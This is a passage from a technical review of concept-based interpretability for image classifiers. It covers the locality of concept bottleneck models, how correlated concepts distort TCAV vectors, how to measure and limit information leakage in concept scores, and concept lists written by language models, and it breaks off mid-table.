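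### Birds and everyday objects

For natural images, Raman and colleagues used CUB and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around objects. They chose ten COCO objects at random as concepts. In CUB, they covered all pixels within 30% of the image's width from the centre of a part, except those closer to another part. The patches were black, but patches in average colours gave similar results on CUB.

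They also tested three newer kinds of CBM. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. A probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) represents each concept by a distribution over vectors, to express uncertainty. A label-free CBM uses a language model and a vision-language model in place of annotators. Each cell of the table gives the change in score with the relevant region covered, then the change with an unrelated region covered.

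| Model | Synthetic shapes | CUB | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| ProbCBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free CBM | – | 0.053 / 0.052 | – |

For the standard CBM on CUB, covering the relevant part with a patch changed the scores by almost the same amount as covering another part. Both changes were small, partly because any one bird lacks most of the attributes and a score near zero can't fall much, but that doesn't explain why they were so similar. Raman and colleagues also tested tail colour and tail shape separately, using only predictions with at least 75% confidence. Covering the tail should have lowered the confidence to around 50%, but even large patches changed it little. They suggest that the model infers the tail from the body or the head,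 perhaps because it had to in training pictures where the tail was hidden.

On COCO, covering the object itself had about one and a half times the effect of covering another object. The predictor relied on the object, but also a good deal on its surroundings.

Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs to reduce the problem. On the synthetic shapes, these models do have lower locality leakage when tested with a designed pattern, at 0.724 and 0.635 compared with 1.000 for the standard CBM. But covering an unrelated shape with a plain patch changes the CEM's scores by 0.355, compared with 0.052 for the standard CBM. For the CEM, this has nearly as much effect as covering the right shape.

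On natural pictures, the newer models barely react to masking, whether the patch is relevant or unrelated. Their small reaction to unrelated patches therefore doesn't show that they look in the right place, since any predictor whose scores hardly move would do as well. The ProbCBM's result on COCO is the best support for the recommendation, because masking the relevant patch had three times the effect of masking the unrelated one. But the difference between the two effects is only 0.016, compared with 0.049 for the standard CBM.

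More varied training data seems to be a better remedy. Raman and colleagues kept between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in the training pictures and measured locality intervention. The more combinations they kept, the smaller the differences between pictures with the same concept. With half of the combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 for the synthetic shapes and 0.14 for CUB and COCO.

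The experiment removed every picture with an excluded combination, so the predictors trained on less variety also had less data. This problem may be larger on CUB, because if Raman and colleagues used the voted labels, leaving out half of the combinations also left out half of the species. Locality intervention can also be low for an accurate predictor that looks in the wrong place, so the result shows more consistent scores but doesn't prove better locality.

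### A bound on the error of a predictor that ignores the concept

If concepts are strongly correlated, a predictor can recognise one without looking for it. Raman and colleagues offer a theorem to show when this is possible. Suppose that a model already knows some concepts perfectly and has *s* clues to an unknown one, each in the form "if the breast is white, the tail is white". Each clue is right with a probability of at least 1 − α when its condition holds, and each condition holds in at least a share β of pictures. Some rule based only on the known concepts then satisfies:

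error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

The rule goes through the clues in order and follows the first one whose condition holds. If none does, it predicts that the concept is absent. The term α covers cases in which the rule follows a clue that turns out to be wrong, and (1 − β)^s covers cases in which no clue applies. With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and s = 10 clues, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.05 + 0.028 = 0.078, so the rule would be wrong in at most 7.8% of pictures, even though it never examines the tail.

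The theorem doesn't include independence as an assumption, but its proof depends on it. The probability that none of the ten clues applies is 0.7¹⁰ only if the clues apply independently of one another. If all ten applied in the same 30% of pictures, none would apply in the other 70%, and the bound would rise to 0.05 + 0.7 = 0.75. The proof also assumes that a clue is just as reliable when the earlier ones don't apply. Without this assumption, the errors of ten clues that each apply in 30% of pictures could add up to 10 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.15, instead of 0.05.

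With these numbers, the theorem explains little if the conditions are independent. Two independent conditions that each hold in 30% of pictures hold together in 9%. If one clue pointed to a white tail and the other to a tail of another colour, one of them would be wrong in every one of those pictures. But with a 5% error rate, the two clues together can be wrong in at most 3% of pictures. All ten clues must therefore point to the same answer. Under the proof's assumptions, that answer is right about 92% of the time, so a predictor could do as well by always giving it.

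CUB illustrates the danger more plainly than the theorem does. With voted labels, a bird's other attributes usually identify its species, and the species determines the tail colour in the label. The theorem's bound doesn't apply here because these attributes are far from independent, but a predictor that ignores the tail can still be almost perfect. Neither argument proves that training will find such a shortcut, though the masking results on CUB suggest that it does.

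### Whether using context is a fault

Using the rest of the image can make a concept predictor more accurate, especially when the relevant part is small, blurred or hidden. For example, a birdwatcher who recognises a red-tailed hawk from the front can report a red tail without seeing it, and will usually be right. Some concepts also can't be judged without their surroundings, since even a person needs to judge the light in a scene to tell white feathers from grey ones.

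Raman and colleagues accept that such correlations can give accurate predictions. But they argue that a concept score is supposed to show that the concept is present, so a score that reflects something else can't support a trustworthy explanation. Such a score is also less reliable when the surroundings change.

The reply is convincing when the concept score serves as an explanation. If a model infers the red tail from the species, "it is a red-tailed hawk because it has a red tail" is circular. The explanation would also fail where it matters most, on a bird with an unusual tail or an altered image. If the aim is only to fill in a missing attribute, using context is legitimate. The reply is less helpful when the part is hidden, because no region of the picture determines the answer. A predictor limited to the tail should then output "unknown", but it can't learn to do so from training data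 that labels every picture yes or no.

### Forcing concepts into small areas

A simple repair is to make the model base each concept score on a small area. *Catch Your Concepts* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a mask that shrinks during training. The model scores each concept at each image position and finds the position with the highest score. It then reduces the scores farther away, only slightly early in training and more strongly later, until just a small spot remains. The method needs no region labels and is only slightly less accurate than an ordinary network. It classified 76.1% of the CUB pictures correctly, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network, and 73.6% of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 76.4%.

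However, the method locates the named part by the model's own highest score and does not check that this score lies on the part. Wan and colleagues compared the scores on CUB with what they would be if the mask were centred on the true part, and the average discrepancy fell from 6.892 to 0.959. Some of this drop may come from the smaller area alone, because fewer active positions leave less room for discrepancy. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss the right feature in fine-grained data or when correlations are misleading, which are the conditions in which locality fails in the first place.

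Saralajew and colleagues found that a model restricted to local evidence can still use the wrong part of the image. They tested a CBM that had to predict each concept from local evidence, and checked whether its strongest activation lay closer to the named part than to another part with the same attribute. With species-level labels, the activation was closer to the named part in 51.9% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The model was using the head, which distinguishes species well, as evidence for every concept. With labels for individual photographs, the figure rose only to 56.9%.

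### Using a vision-language model to locate concepts

Three methods from 2025 get concept information from CLIP, a vision-language model that places images and text in one space and so can score how well an image matches a phrase. None of them needs people to mark regions in the training images, but they use CLIP differently.

Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) present SALF-CBM, a "spatially-aware and label-free concept bottleneck model", in *Show and Tell*. They draw a red circle on a training picture, which makes CLIP focus on the area inside it, and record how well CLIP matches the picture to each phrase on the concept list. Repeating this at 49 positions gives a 7 × 7 map for each concept. They then train a layer to reproduce these maps from the activations of an existing network, average each map into one score, and train a linear classifier on the scores. But CLIP still processes the whole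 picture, so context outside the circle can influence the training maps.

The maps give users a finer way to correct the model. In one example, SALF-CBM misclassified a traffic light as a parking meter. Raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the part of the image showing the traffic light changed the prediction to "traffic light".

With a final layer that uses only a few concepts per class, SALF-CBM correctly classified 74.35% of the pictures in CUB, 46.73% in Places365 and 75.32% in ImageNet. These accuracies are 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points below those of the original networks. A version that could use all the concepts was half a point worse than the original on CUB and slightly better on the other two datasets.

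The localisation test was easier than the task the method was designed for. Benou and Riklin Raviv trained a separate version whose concepts were the ImageNet classes themselves, such as "an image of a goose", and compared its maps with outlines of the whole object in 4,276 pictures. The average IoU was 58.3%, against 55.8% for the best of the heat-map techniques they tested. A whole goose is much easier to locate than its beak, and the test gives no direct evidence that a map for "red tail" falls on the tail.

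Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) present LCBM in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. The model cuts each training picture into patches and uses CLIP to score how well each patch matches each phrase, so the rest of the picture can't affect the score. They found that localisation was worse with patches 32 pixels wide than with patches 56 pixels wide, and suggest that CLIP has difficulty identifying which part of the bird a small patch shows.

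LCBM gives each concept a prototype, a vector that represents how the concept typically looks in the network's activations, rather than copying CLIP's scores directly. For each patch, CLIP selects the seven most likely concepts, and the model learns to classify pictures from a mix of their prototypes, weighted by how closely each matches the patch. Through this training, the prototypes come to match parts that recur across pictures. An extra penalty pushes the model to base each concept score on the patches that match that concept's prototype.

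Jeon and colleagues tested LCBM by marking the true positions of parts in a sample of images and making heat maps for the concepts. They compared it with a label-free CBM and with VLG-CBM, which is trained with boxes from an object detector. The table gives the CUB results as percentages.

| Measure | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | LCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map includes the part's marked point | 65.3 | 53.8 | 72.4 |
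| IoU with the part's box | 28.3 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Share of the box covered | 37.6 | 30.6 | 51.2 |
| Concept score left after blanking out the box | 87.2 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Classification accuracy | 73.2 | 76.5 | 75.2 |

LCBM is better on every measure of location, but by less than the share of the box it covers suggests. The IoU hardly rose, so the highlighted area must also have grown outside the box. If the averages came from a single concept, the highlighted area would have grown from about 0.7 to 1.2 times the size of the box. The gain was clearer on pictures of cars, where the IoU rose from 18.2% to 30.4%. On pictures of skin lesions, the label-free CBM's heat map included the marked point slightly more often than LCBM's.

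The blanking test checks locality more directly, and its results are less encouraging. With the named part blanked out, LCBM's concept scores on CUB still kept 79% of their value on average. Jeon and colleagues don't report what happens when an unrelated part is blanked out instead. Raman and colleagues' results show that this comparison can change the conclusion, because blanking out an unrelated patch may lower the score just as much. LCBM loses little accuracy, at most about two points compared with VLG-CBM on the four datasets Jeon and colleagues used.

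Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, explain an existing classifier instead of building a new one, so their method doesn't reduce its accuracy. They add a branch that takes the classifier's activations from several layers and is trained to reproduce CLIP's representation of the whole picture. The concept score measures how closely the branch's output matches a phrase. To locate the concept, they sum the channels' activation maps, weighting each map by how strongly its channel affects the score. The location comes entirely from the classifier's activations, and CLIP provides only the meaning of the phrase.

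They also measure how much the class score drops when they mask the channels that matter most to a concept. In one case, a classifier mislabelled an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. Their method indicated that "yellow" counted strongly against "indigo bunting", and when they covered the yellow areas of the picture, the classifier gave the right answer.

Kuroki and Yamasaki tested the regions against the pixel masks in Broden. Their accuracy measure is 0 for a random region and 1 for a perfect one, and they count a concept as found if it scores above 0.5. CE-FAM found 43.6% of objects, 25.5% of materials, 18.5% of parts and 11.4% of colours. CLIP-Dissect, which matches each concept to a single channel, found fewer objects (21.5%) and parts (11.3%) but more colours (27.0%).

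These figures overstate how well the methods would work for a user who doesn't already know where the concept is, because each method could propose four regions and the test kept the one closest to the true mask. When only the first choice counted, CE-FAM's average over the four kinds of concept fell from 24.7% to 14.9%, and CLIP-Dissect's from 19.9% to 10.5%. Kuroki and Yamasaki note that CLIP tends to respond to the most prominent features of a picture and has difficulty with finer ones, which fits the poor result for parts.

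### Marking a few pictures by hand

A few region labels may be worth the effort if methods that avoid them work poorly for small parts. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a CBM with a separate unit for locating each body part. A fixed table links every concept to its part, so only the tail unit can supply the score for "red tail". Concepts such as size and shape have their own unit, which can use any area of the image. During training, a penalty moves each unit towards a point that someone has marked on its part. Marking these points on well under 1% of the training images raised pointing accuracy from near chance to about three quarters of the level reached by marking every image.

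An explanation that points at the tail may still rely on evidence from elsewhere in the image. The units take as input the activations of a vision transformer, in which every position exchanges information with every other, so the activations at the tail may already contain information about the head. Checking for this would require covering the head and the tail in turn, as in the masking test of Raman and colleagues.

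## Concepts that occur together

A model that uses the right part of an image can still confuse two concepts found there. The colour and shape of a red triangle cover the same pixels, so no mask or box can separate them. Separating them requires pictures in which one appears without the other, and such pictures may be rare or missing.

### How a "red" vector comes to include triangles

Suppose a layer represents red by a direction *r* and triangles by a direction *t*. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles, so r · t = 0. An analyst wants a CAV for "red", but all the red examples are triangles and most of the random pictures contain no triangle. A linear classifier can then separate the two sets by colour, by shape or by both. If it uses both equally, the vector is

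v = (r + t) / √2

where dividing by √2 keeps the length at 1. Now take a class whose score depends only on triangles, so that its gradient is *t* for every picture. The sensitivity to "red" is

S = t · v = (t · r + t · t) / √2 = (0 + 1) / √2 ≈ 0.71

S is positive for every picture of the class, so the TCAV score for "red" is 1, the highest possible, even though colour has no effect on the class. If the share of *t* is much smaller, with v = 0.995r + 0.1t, S falls to 0.1, but the TCAV score stays at 1 because it depends only on the sign of S. The usual significance test doesn't detect the error, because a vector containing *t* raises the class score consistently.

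### Red triangles in Elements

Nicolson and colleagues looked for this effect with Elements, a synthetic dataset they built for the purpose. Each picture contains several objects, and the researcher controls seven properties of each object, including colour, shape, texture and position. The researcher also defines the classes by these properties, so a network that classifies the pictures accurately must use the right ones. The explanation can then be compared with this known answer.

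They trained three networks on versions of Elements that differed only in the link between red and triangles. In the first version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangles always appeared together. The cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors was not positive in the first network and was positive but small in the second. In the third, the two vectors were nearly as similar as two "red" vectors from different training runs.

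The small similarity was enough to make TCAV's scores misleading. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on the unlinked version had high scores only for "stripes" and "triangle". The network trained on the version in which only triangles could be red also had a high score for "red". Yet it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles among the 5,000 test pictures, whatever their colour. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use red, and that the score comes from the similarity of the vectors.

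The perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red to recognise a striped triangle. But it might still have learned to treat red as extra evidence, because in this version every red shape is a triangle. The TCAV score alone can't settle the question, but testing the network on red striped squares, which its training data lacked, would help.

Concepts that exclude each other also affect one another's vectors. A shape in Elements has only one colour, and the vectors for different colours often had negative cosine similarity, so the "red" vector also represented "not blue" and "not green". Suppose the "red" vector is v = (r − b)/√2, where *r* and *b* are the directions for red and blue. If a class's score only falls when blue is present, its gradient is −b and its sensitivity to "red" is again 0.71. This would suggest that red favours the class, although any colour except blue would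 have the same effect.

### Position and layer

A CAV can include position just as it can include shape. In a convolutional layer, it has a weight for every channel at every position of the activation grid. So if all the striped examples have their stripes on the right, the CAV will stand for "stripes on the right".

Nicolson and colleagues make this visible by calculating the spatial norms of a CAV. They arrange its weights in the layer's grid and take the length of the weight vector at each position. With two channels and weights of 0.3 and 0.4 at a position, the norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Where the norm is close to zero, the gradient contributes almost nothing to the sensitivity S. Examples with red shapes anywhere in the picture gave even norms, at least when averaged over many training runs, while examples with red shapes on one side gave high norms on that side.

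Such vectors can be useful if the analyst makes them on purpose. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the TCAV scores were high for stripes and triangles on the left, but the scores for the same concepts on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their location.

Explanations can also change with the layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although the vectors for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues score agreement between layers from 0, when half give a positive influence and half a negative one, to 1, when all give the same sign. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for an ImageNet network, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were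 0.5 or lower. With four layers, a score of 0.5 means that one layer has the opposite sign from the other three. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing more than one.

### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues then applied these checks to a network they had trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They used 12 clinical concepts labelled by experts, such as irregular streaks. They added three possible confounders, features unrelated to the disease that a network might still rely on: a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders.

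The vectors for clinical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the negative examples were random pictures; guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the negatives were lesions that the experts had labelled "absent" for the concept. The vectors for the confounders were 80 to 90% accurate, perhaps because the confounders are visually simpler.

The "absent" negatives improved accuracy but brought a new problem. The vector for "regular" blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for "irregular" ones and a zero or negative similarity with every other concept, although one would expect "regular" and "irregular" to point in different directions. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because the two vectors shared their negative examples.

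A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let *p* and *q* be the average activations for lesions with regular and irregular vessels, and *n* the average for lesions without visible vessels. Suppose that each CAV is simply the difference between two averages, and that *p*, *q* and *n* have length 1 and are at right angles. Then

(p − n) · (q − n) = p · q − p · n − n · q + n · n = 1

Each difference has length √2, so the cosine similarity is 1/2, although *p* and *q* have nothing in common. Both differences point away from *n*, so both partly mean "vessels are visible".

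Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked sensible. They were high for irregular features in malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many were consistent across layers. They were also similar whichever negatives the researchers used. A doctor could easily have taken them as evidence that the network uses these features as an expert would.

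The more accurate vectors for confounders also gave mostly inconclusive results. A ruler appeared to make a malignant prediction more likely in one layer and less likely in another, although the accuracies of the two layers' vectors differed by less than a percentage point. There was weak evidence that dark corners influenced the predictions.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

The concept scores in a CBM have a similar problem. The true label for "red tail" is yes or no, but most CBMs give the class predictor a soft score such as 0.83, and its exact value can carry information about other concepts or the class.

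*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points. The table simplifies the example by using only each cluster's height. The concept is "above zero", and the score is the standard logistic function of the height.

| Height | True concept | Class | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | no | A | 0.12 |
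| −1 | no | B | 0.27 |
| 1 | yes | A | 0.73 |
| 2 | yes | B | 0.88 |

The true concept doesn't help predict the class, because half of the "yes" points and half of the "no" points belong to class A. But a point's soft score identifies its cluster and therefore its class. In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, a classifier was right 85.6% of the time using soft scores, but only 49.5% of the time when the scores were rounded to yes or no.

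*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in pictures of handwritten digits. Its CBM had two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", and had to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and predictions based on them should have been right half the time. The CBM was right 69% of the time. They had trained its concept predictor before the label predictor, so the class labels couldn't have influenced the concept scores.

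Their explanation is that a soft score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". A 9 may lie closer to that boundary than a 0 does, and the label predictor can learn from such differences. Even the scores for meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, revealed much about the digits, and more information leaked as the number of these concepts grew.

An incomplete concept list makes leakage worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. They trained a CBM jointly on concept labels for only two of the numbers. With the true labels for those two concepts, a classifier ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 87.5% of the time. The CBM did so 99.9% of the time, which was possible only because its concept scores also carried information about the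 third number. Either score alone predicted the sign of that number with a ranking accuracy of about 75%. An extra unlabelled unit, meant to hold the missing concept, didn't reliably do so.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example of the harm. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode the spread in its score for tumour grade. If a doctor corrects the grade, she also changes the hidden information about the spread, and the new recommendation may be wrong for a reason she can't see.

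### Hard concepts

A hard CBM rounds every concept score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor, which removes the extra digits. This usually lowers accuracy, and Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tried to recover some of what was lost. Their model predicts the hard concepts one after another, so each prediction can take the earlier ones into account, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). The model also has a side channel of hard values for information missing from the concept list. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that this side channel makes the model harder to interpret and correct.

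Rounding also discards useful information about uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which one class consists of points whose concept is impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept helps identify the class. Rounding the concept predictions to hard labels gave 51.9% accuracy. They then ran the concept predictor many times with random units switched off, rounded each answer and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the four-cluster data stayed at chance. Like an unrounded prediction, the average can fall between 0 and 1, but only when the rounded answers disagree.

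Researchers disagree about whether hard concepts can leak. Parisini and colleagues treat hard, independently trained CBMs as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues suspect that hard concepts leak too, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more information about the digits than one might expect.

Part of this disagreement is about what "leakage" means. Ten yes-or-no predictions can distinguish up to 1,024 kinds of picture, but if leakage means information beyond what the true labels contain, then information the labels also contain doesn't count. Hard (yes-or-no) predictions can still leak information through their mistakes. For example, if a predictor wrongly reports a red tail for every bird of one species, that mistake helps to identify the species.

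### Measuring leakage

Recent work measures leakage by mutual information, written I(a; b). This is the number of bits by which knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b* on average. The uncertainty itself is the entropy, H, which is 1 bit for two equally likely classes. Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ add about the class y for someone who already knows the true concepts c:

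I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the four-cluster example, knowing the true concept leaves the class completely uncertain, so H(y | c) is 1 bit. The soft score removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is also 1 bit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already used the same quantity.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing how well the two predict the class. On synthetic data, the estimates generally fell when the researchers reduced the leakage built into the scores. But the result depended on the type of classifier, and some estimates were negative, though the true quantity can't be. They didn't test the measure on real images.

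The measure also cannot detect leakage when the true concepts determine the class, because H(y | c) is then zero and so is the measure, whatever the scores contain. This is the case for CUB with its voted labels. A score for "red tail" could identify the exact species on its own, and the measure would still be zero.

Parisini and colleagues avoid this by examining each concept separately. Their concepts–task leakage score for concept *i* is

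CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

With 200 equally common species, H(y) is about 7.6 bits, and a yes-or-no label can supply at most 1 bit. A "red tail" score that identified the species would supply all 7.6 bits, so its CTL would be at least 0.87. A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares the information two predicted concepts share with the information their true labels share. Neither measure can detect information that appears only when several scores are combined.

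These scores can show differences between models that accuracy does not show. Parisini and colleagues compared two CBMs trained on pictures of simple 3D objects, both of which predicted every concept and class correctly. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model still did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other did 67 percentage points worse. The second model had higher CTL and ICL.

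Across a range of CBMs trained on CUB, CTL had a correlation of 0.72 with the accuracy lost in this way, compared with 0.44 for an older leakage score. On skin lesions the correlations were 0.49 and −0.06. CTL is therefore the better indicator of this loss, but on skin lesions it explained only about a quarter of the variation. Giving the concept error more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

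### The argument for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues for controlling leakage rather than removing it. He considers incomplete concept lists normal outside the laboratory. If the listed concepts don't determine the class, a model that passes on no other information can't be accurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model.

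He calls leakage benign if the extra part of the representation holds the information about the class that the listed concepts lack, and if each concept has its own component, so that correcting it leaves the extra part intact. To encourage this, he adds a training penalty equal to the class error that remains after every concept is set to its true value. Training then favors a model that uses the corrected concepts and keeps the missing information where corrections don't overwrite it.

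His main test used 22 of the 112 concepts in CUB. He compared an independently trained CBM with a model that had 500 unlabelled units in addition to its 22 concept scores and was trained with a heavy penalty.

| | Independent CBM | Model with 500 extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Species named correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Ranking accuracy for concepts | 93.9% | 93.7% |

Correcting concepts raised the accuracy of the model with extra units but hardly affected similar models without the penalty. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species with those in the independent CBM. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, close to the 4.5 shared by two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0. He asks why anyone should call the independent model interpretable and not the model with extra units and the penalty.

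These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections, but they are weaker evidence that the model is equally interpretable. Its extra information is mostly in separate units, so the test is more about a side channel than about a "red tail" score that also encodes other information. Comparing the largest weights also reveals little about the other units, because hundreds of small weights can add up and a unit with a small weight can still matter if its activations are large. The model's lead of 26 percentage points must come largely from information outside the named concepts. Replacing the side channel's output, as Debot and Marra do, would directly measure how much the model depends on it.

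Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully explain the class either if its list of concepts is incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. He accepts that leakage can be harmful, but sets aside the risk that leaked information may include misleading correlations that fail on new data, because this risk isn't unique to concept-based models. People often want concept explanations in order to find such correlations, so this exception matters a lot to them. He hypothesises that the penalty keeps concepts in their own components because training favours simple solutions.

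### Choosing negative examples

For CAVs, the cheapest repair is to choose better negative examples. Suppose again that a CAV is the difference between two average activations, and that the activations for colour and shape simply add up. If all the positive examples are red triangles and a third of the negatives are triangles, none of them red, the difference is

r + (1 − 1/3)t = r + 0.67t

If all the negatives are triangles of other colours, the positives and negatives have equal shares of triangles, so *t* cancels out and leaves *r* minus the average of the other colours. If all the negatives were blue, the vector would be *r* − *b*, which also points away from blue. The negatives should therefore include many colours.

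The same reasoning suggests that, in the melanoma case, lesions with regular vessels would be better negatives for "irregular vessels" than lesions with no visible vessels, because the vector would then have to represent the irregularity. But this works only if the dataset has pictures in which one concept varies while the other stays the same. If red and triangles always appear together, no choice of negatives from the dataset can separate them.

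### Separating concepts during or after training

Another approach is to change the network itself. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) replace one of its normalisation layers with a module that removes the correlations between its directions, then rotates the axes so that examples of each concept have their largest values along a separate axis. They report that this doesn't reduce accuracy.

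Mahinpei and colleagues found that concept whitening doesn't prevent leakage. They trained a network with concept whitening to decide whether a digit was less than 4, with one axis for "is 1", another for "is 2" and some unlabelled axes. It passed all the purity tests that Chen and colleagues had proposed, but any of the three concepts "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3" could still be predicted from any of the axes. One reason is that the tests reduce each axis to a single number per picture, while later layers receive a map of values. Another is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If *x* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *x* and *x*² have zero correlation, even though *x* determines *x*².

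Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network alone and adjust the CAVs. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men, and their vectors point in similar directions. The researchers train all the vectors at once and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit their concepts. The rows of *C* are the vectors, so CCᵀ contains their similarities to one another, and it would equal *I* if the vectors were all at right angles. Two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.6 add 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 to the penalty before it is multiplied by α. If α is too large, the vectors end up at right angles but no longer represent their concepts. A user can also put more weight on chosen pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie".

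Erogullari and colleagues tested this on CelebA and on synthetic birds, where they had paired each type of beak with a particular tail in 70% of cases. In both, the vectors became almost or completely perpendicular and detected their concepts nearly as well as before. They also report that the new vectors are better for editing, such as adding a necktie to a generated face without adding a moustache.

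But right angles don't guarantee that each vector has the right meaning. Suppose the "triangle" vector is *t* and the "red" vector is (r + t)/√2, so the angle between them is 45°. If the adjustment turns each by 22.5° in opposite directions, they are at right angles. The "red" vector is now 0.92r + 0.38t and the "triangle" vector is 0.92t − 0.38r. A class that depends only on triangles still has a positive sensitivity to "red" (0.38), so its TCAV score for "red" is still 1. The adjustment has also made the "triangle" vector worse, because it now means "triangle and not red".

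The term L_CAV may favour a better pair, but it relies on the same correlated examples that caused the problem. High accuracy on pictures with the same correlations doesn't show that the problem is fixed, because a vector that includes triangles will also rank red triangles highly. The editing results are better evidence because they show what happens when a vector is used to change one property.

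### Whether concepts should be independent

Whether to separate two concepts depends on why they occur together. A ruler can appear beside any lesion, so a vector for "ruler" shouldn't include malignancy. Similarly, a vector for "beard" shouldn't include ties, because a man can have a beard without wearing a tie. But a shape that is entirely red can't also be blue, so a network that represents the two colours by opposed directions has learned a real relationship. Forcing those directions to be perpendicular would remove that relationship and describe the network less accurately.

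Many cases lie between these. The sky is often blue, and Nicolson and colleagues argue that one shouldn't treat the two concepts as independent. They recommend checking whether the similarities between vectors match the expected relationships, and considering that a high TCAV score may be due to a related concept. A separate "blue" vector is still useful for asking what a network would do with a grey sky, if the network has learned to distinguish colour from sky. If it hasn't, a perpendicular vector describes a distinction that the network doesn't make.

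In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build the expected relationships among concepts and classes into a CBM. A graph specifies which concepts may influence one another and which may influence each class, and the model blocks all other connections. Concepts that exclude each other share a fixed total probability, so raising the probability of one lowers the rest. Correcting a general concept such as "clothes" can also update a more specific one such as "tops". Kalampalikis and colleagues report that the design can avoid leakage, which they define as accuracy above the best possible with the true concepts. However, either someone has to supply the graph, which adds to the work of listing and labelling concepts, or an automatic method has to discover it.

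The ICL score of Parisini and colleagues also allows for real relationships, because it counts only the information that two predicted concepts share beyond what their true labels share. Beards and neckties can be as closely linked in the model as they are in the data without raising the score. But the labels used as the standard may exaggerate the link. On CUB with its voted labels, a model that inferred both tail colour and wing colour from the species would get an ICL of zero for the pair.

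## Concept lists written by language models

A standard CBM needs people to list the concepts and then label every training picture with them. Knab and colleagues call these two jobs concept semantics (which concepts to use and what they mean) and concept grounding (how to detect them in pictures). Several methods now use a language model for the first job and a vision-language model such as CLIP for the second. These methods still produce a CBM with a fixed list of phrases, but people only have to label the classes.

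### The label-free CBM

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn an existing network into a CBM in four steps. First, they give the language model GPT-3 the name of each class and ask, in three separate prompts, for the most important features for recognising the class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to.

The second step removes some of the phrases with five filters. The table shows how this changed the list for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

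| Reason for removal | Examples removed | Phrases left |
|---|---|---|
| (GPT-3's list) | – | 177 |
| Longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
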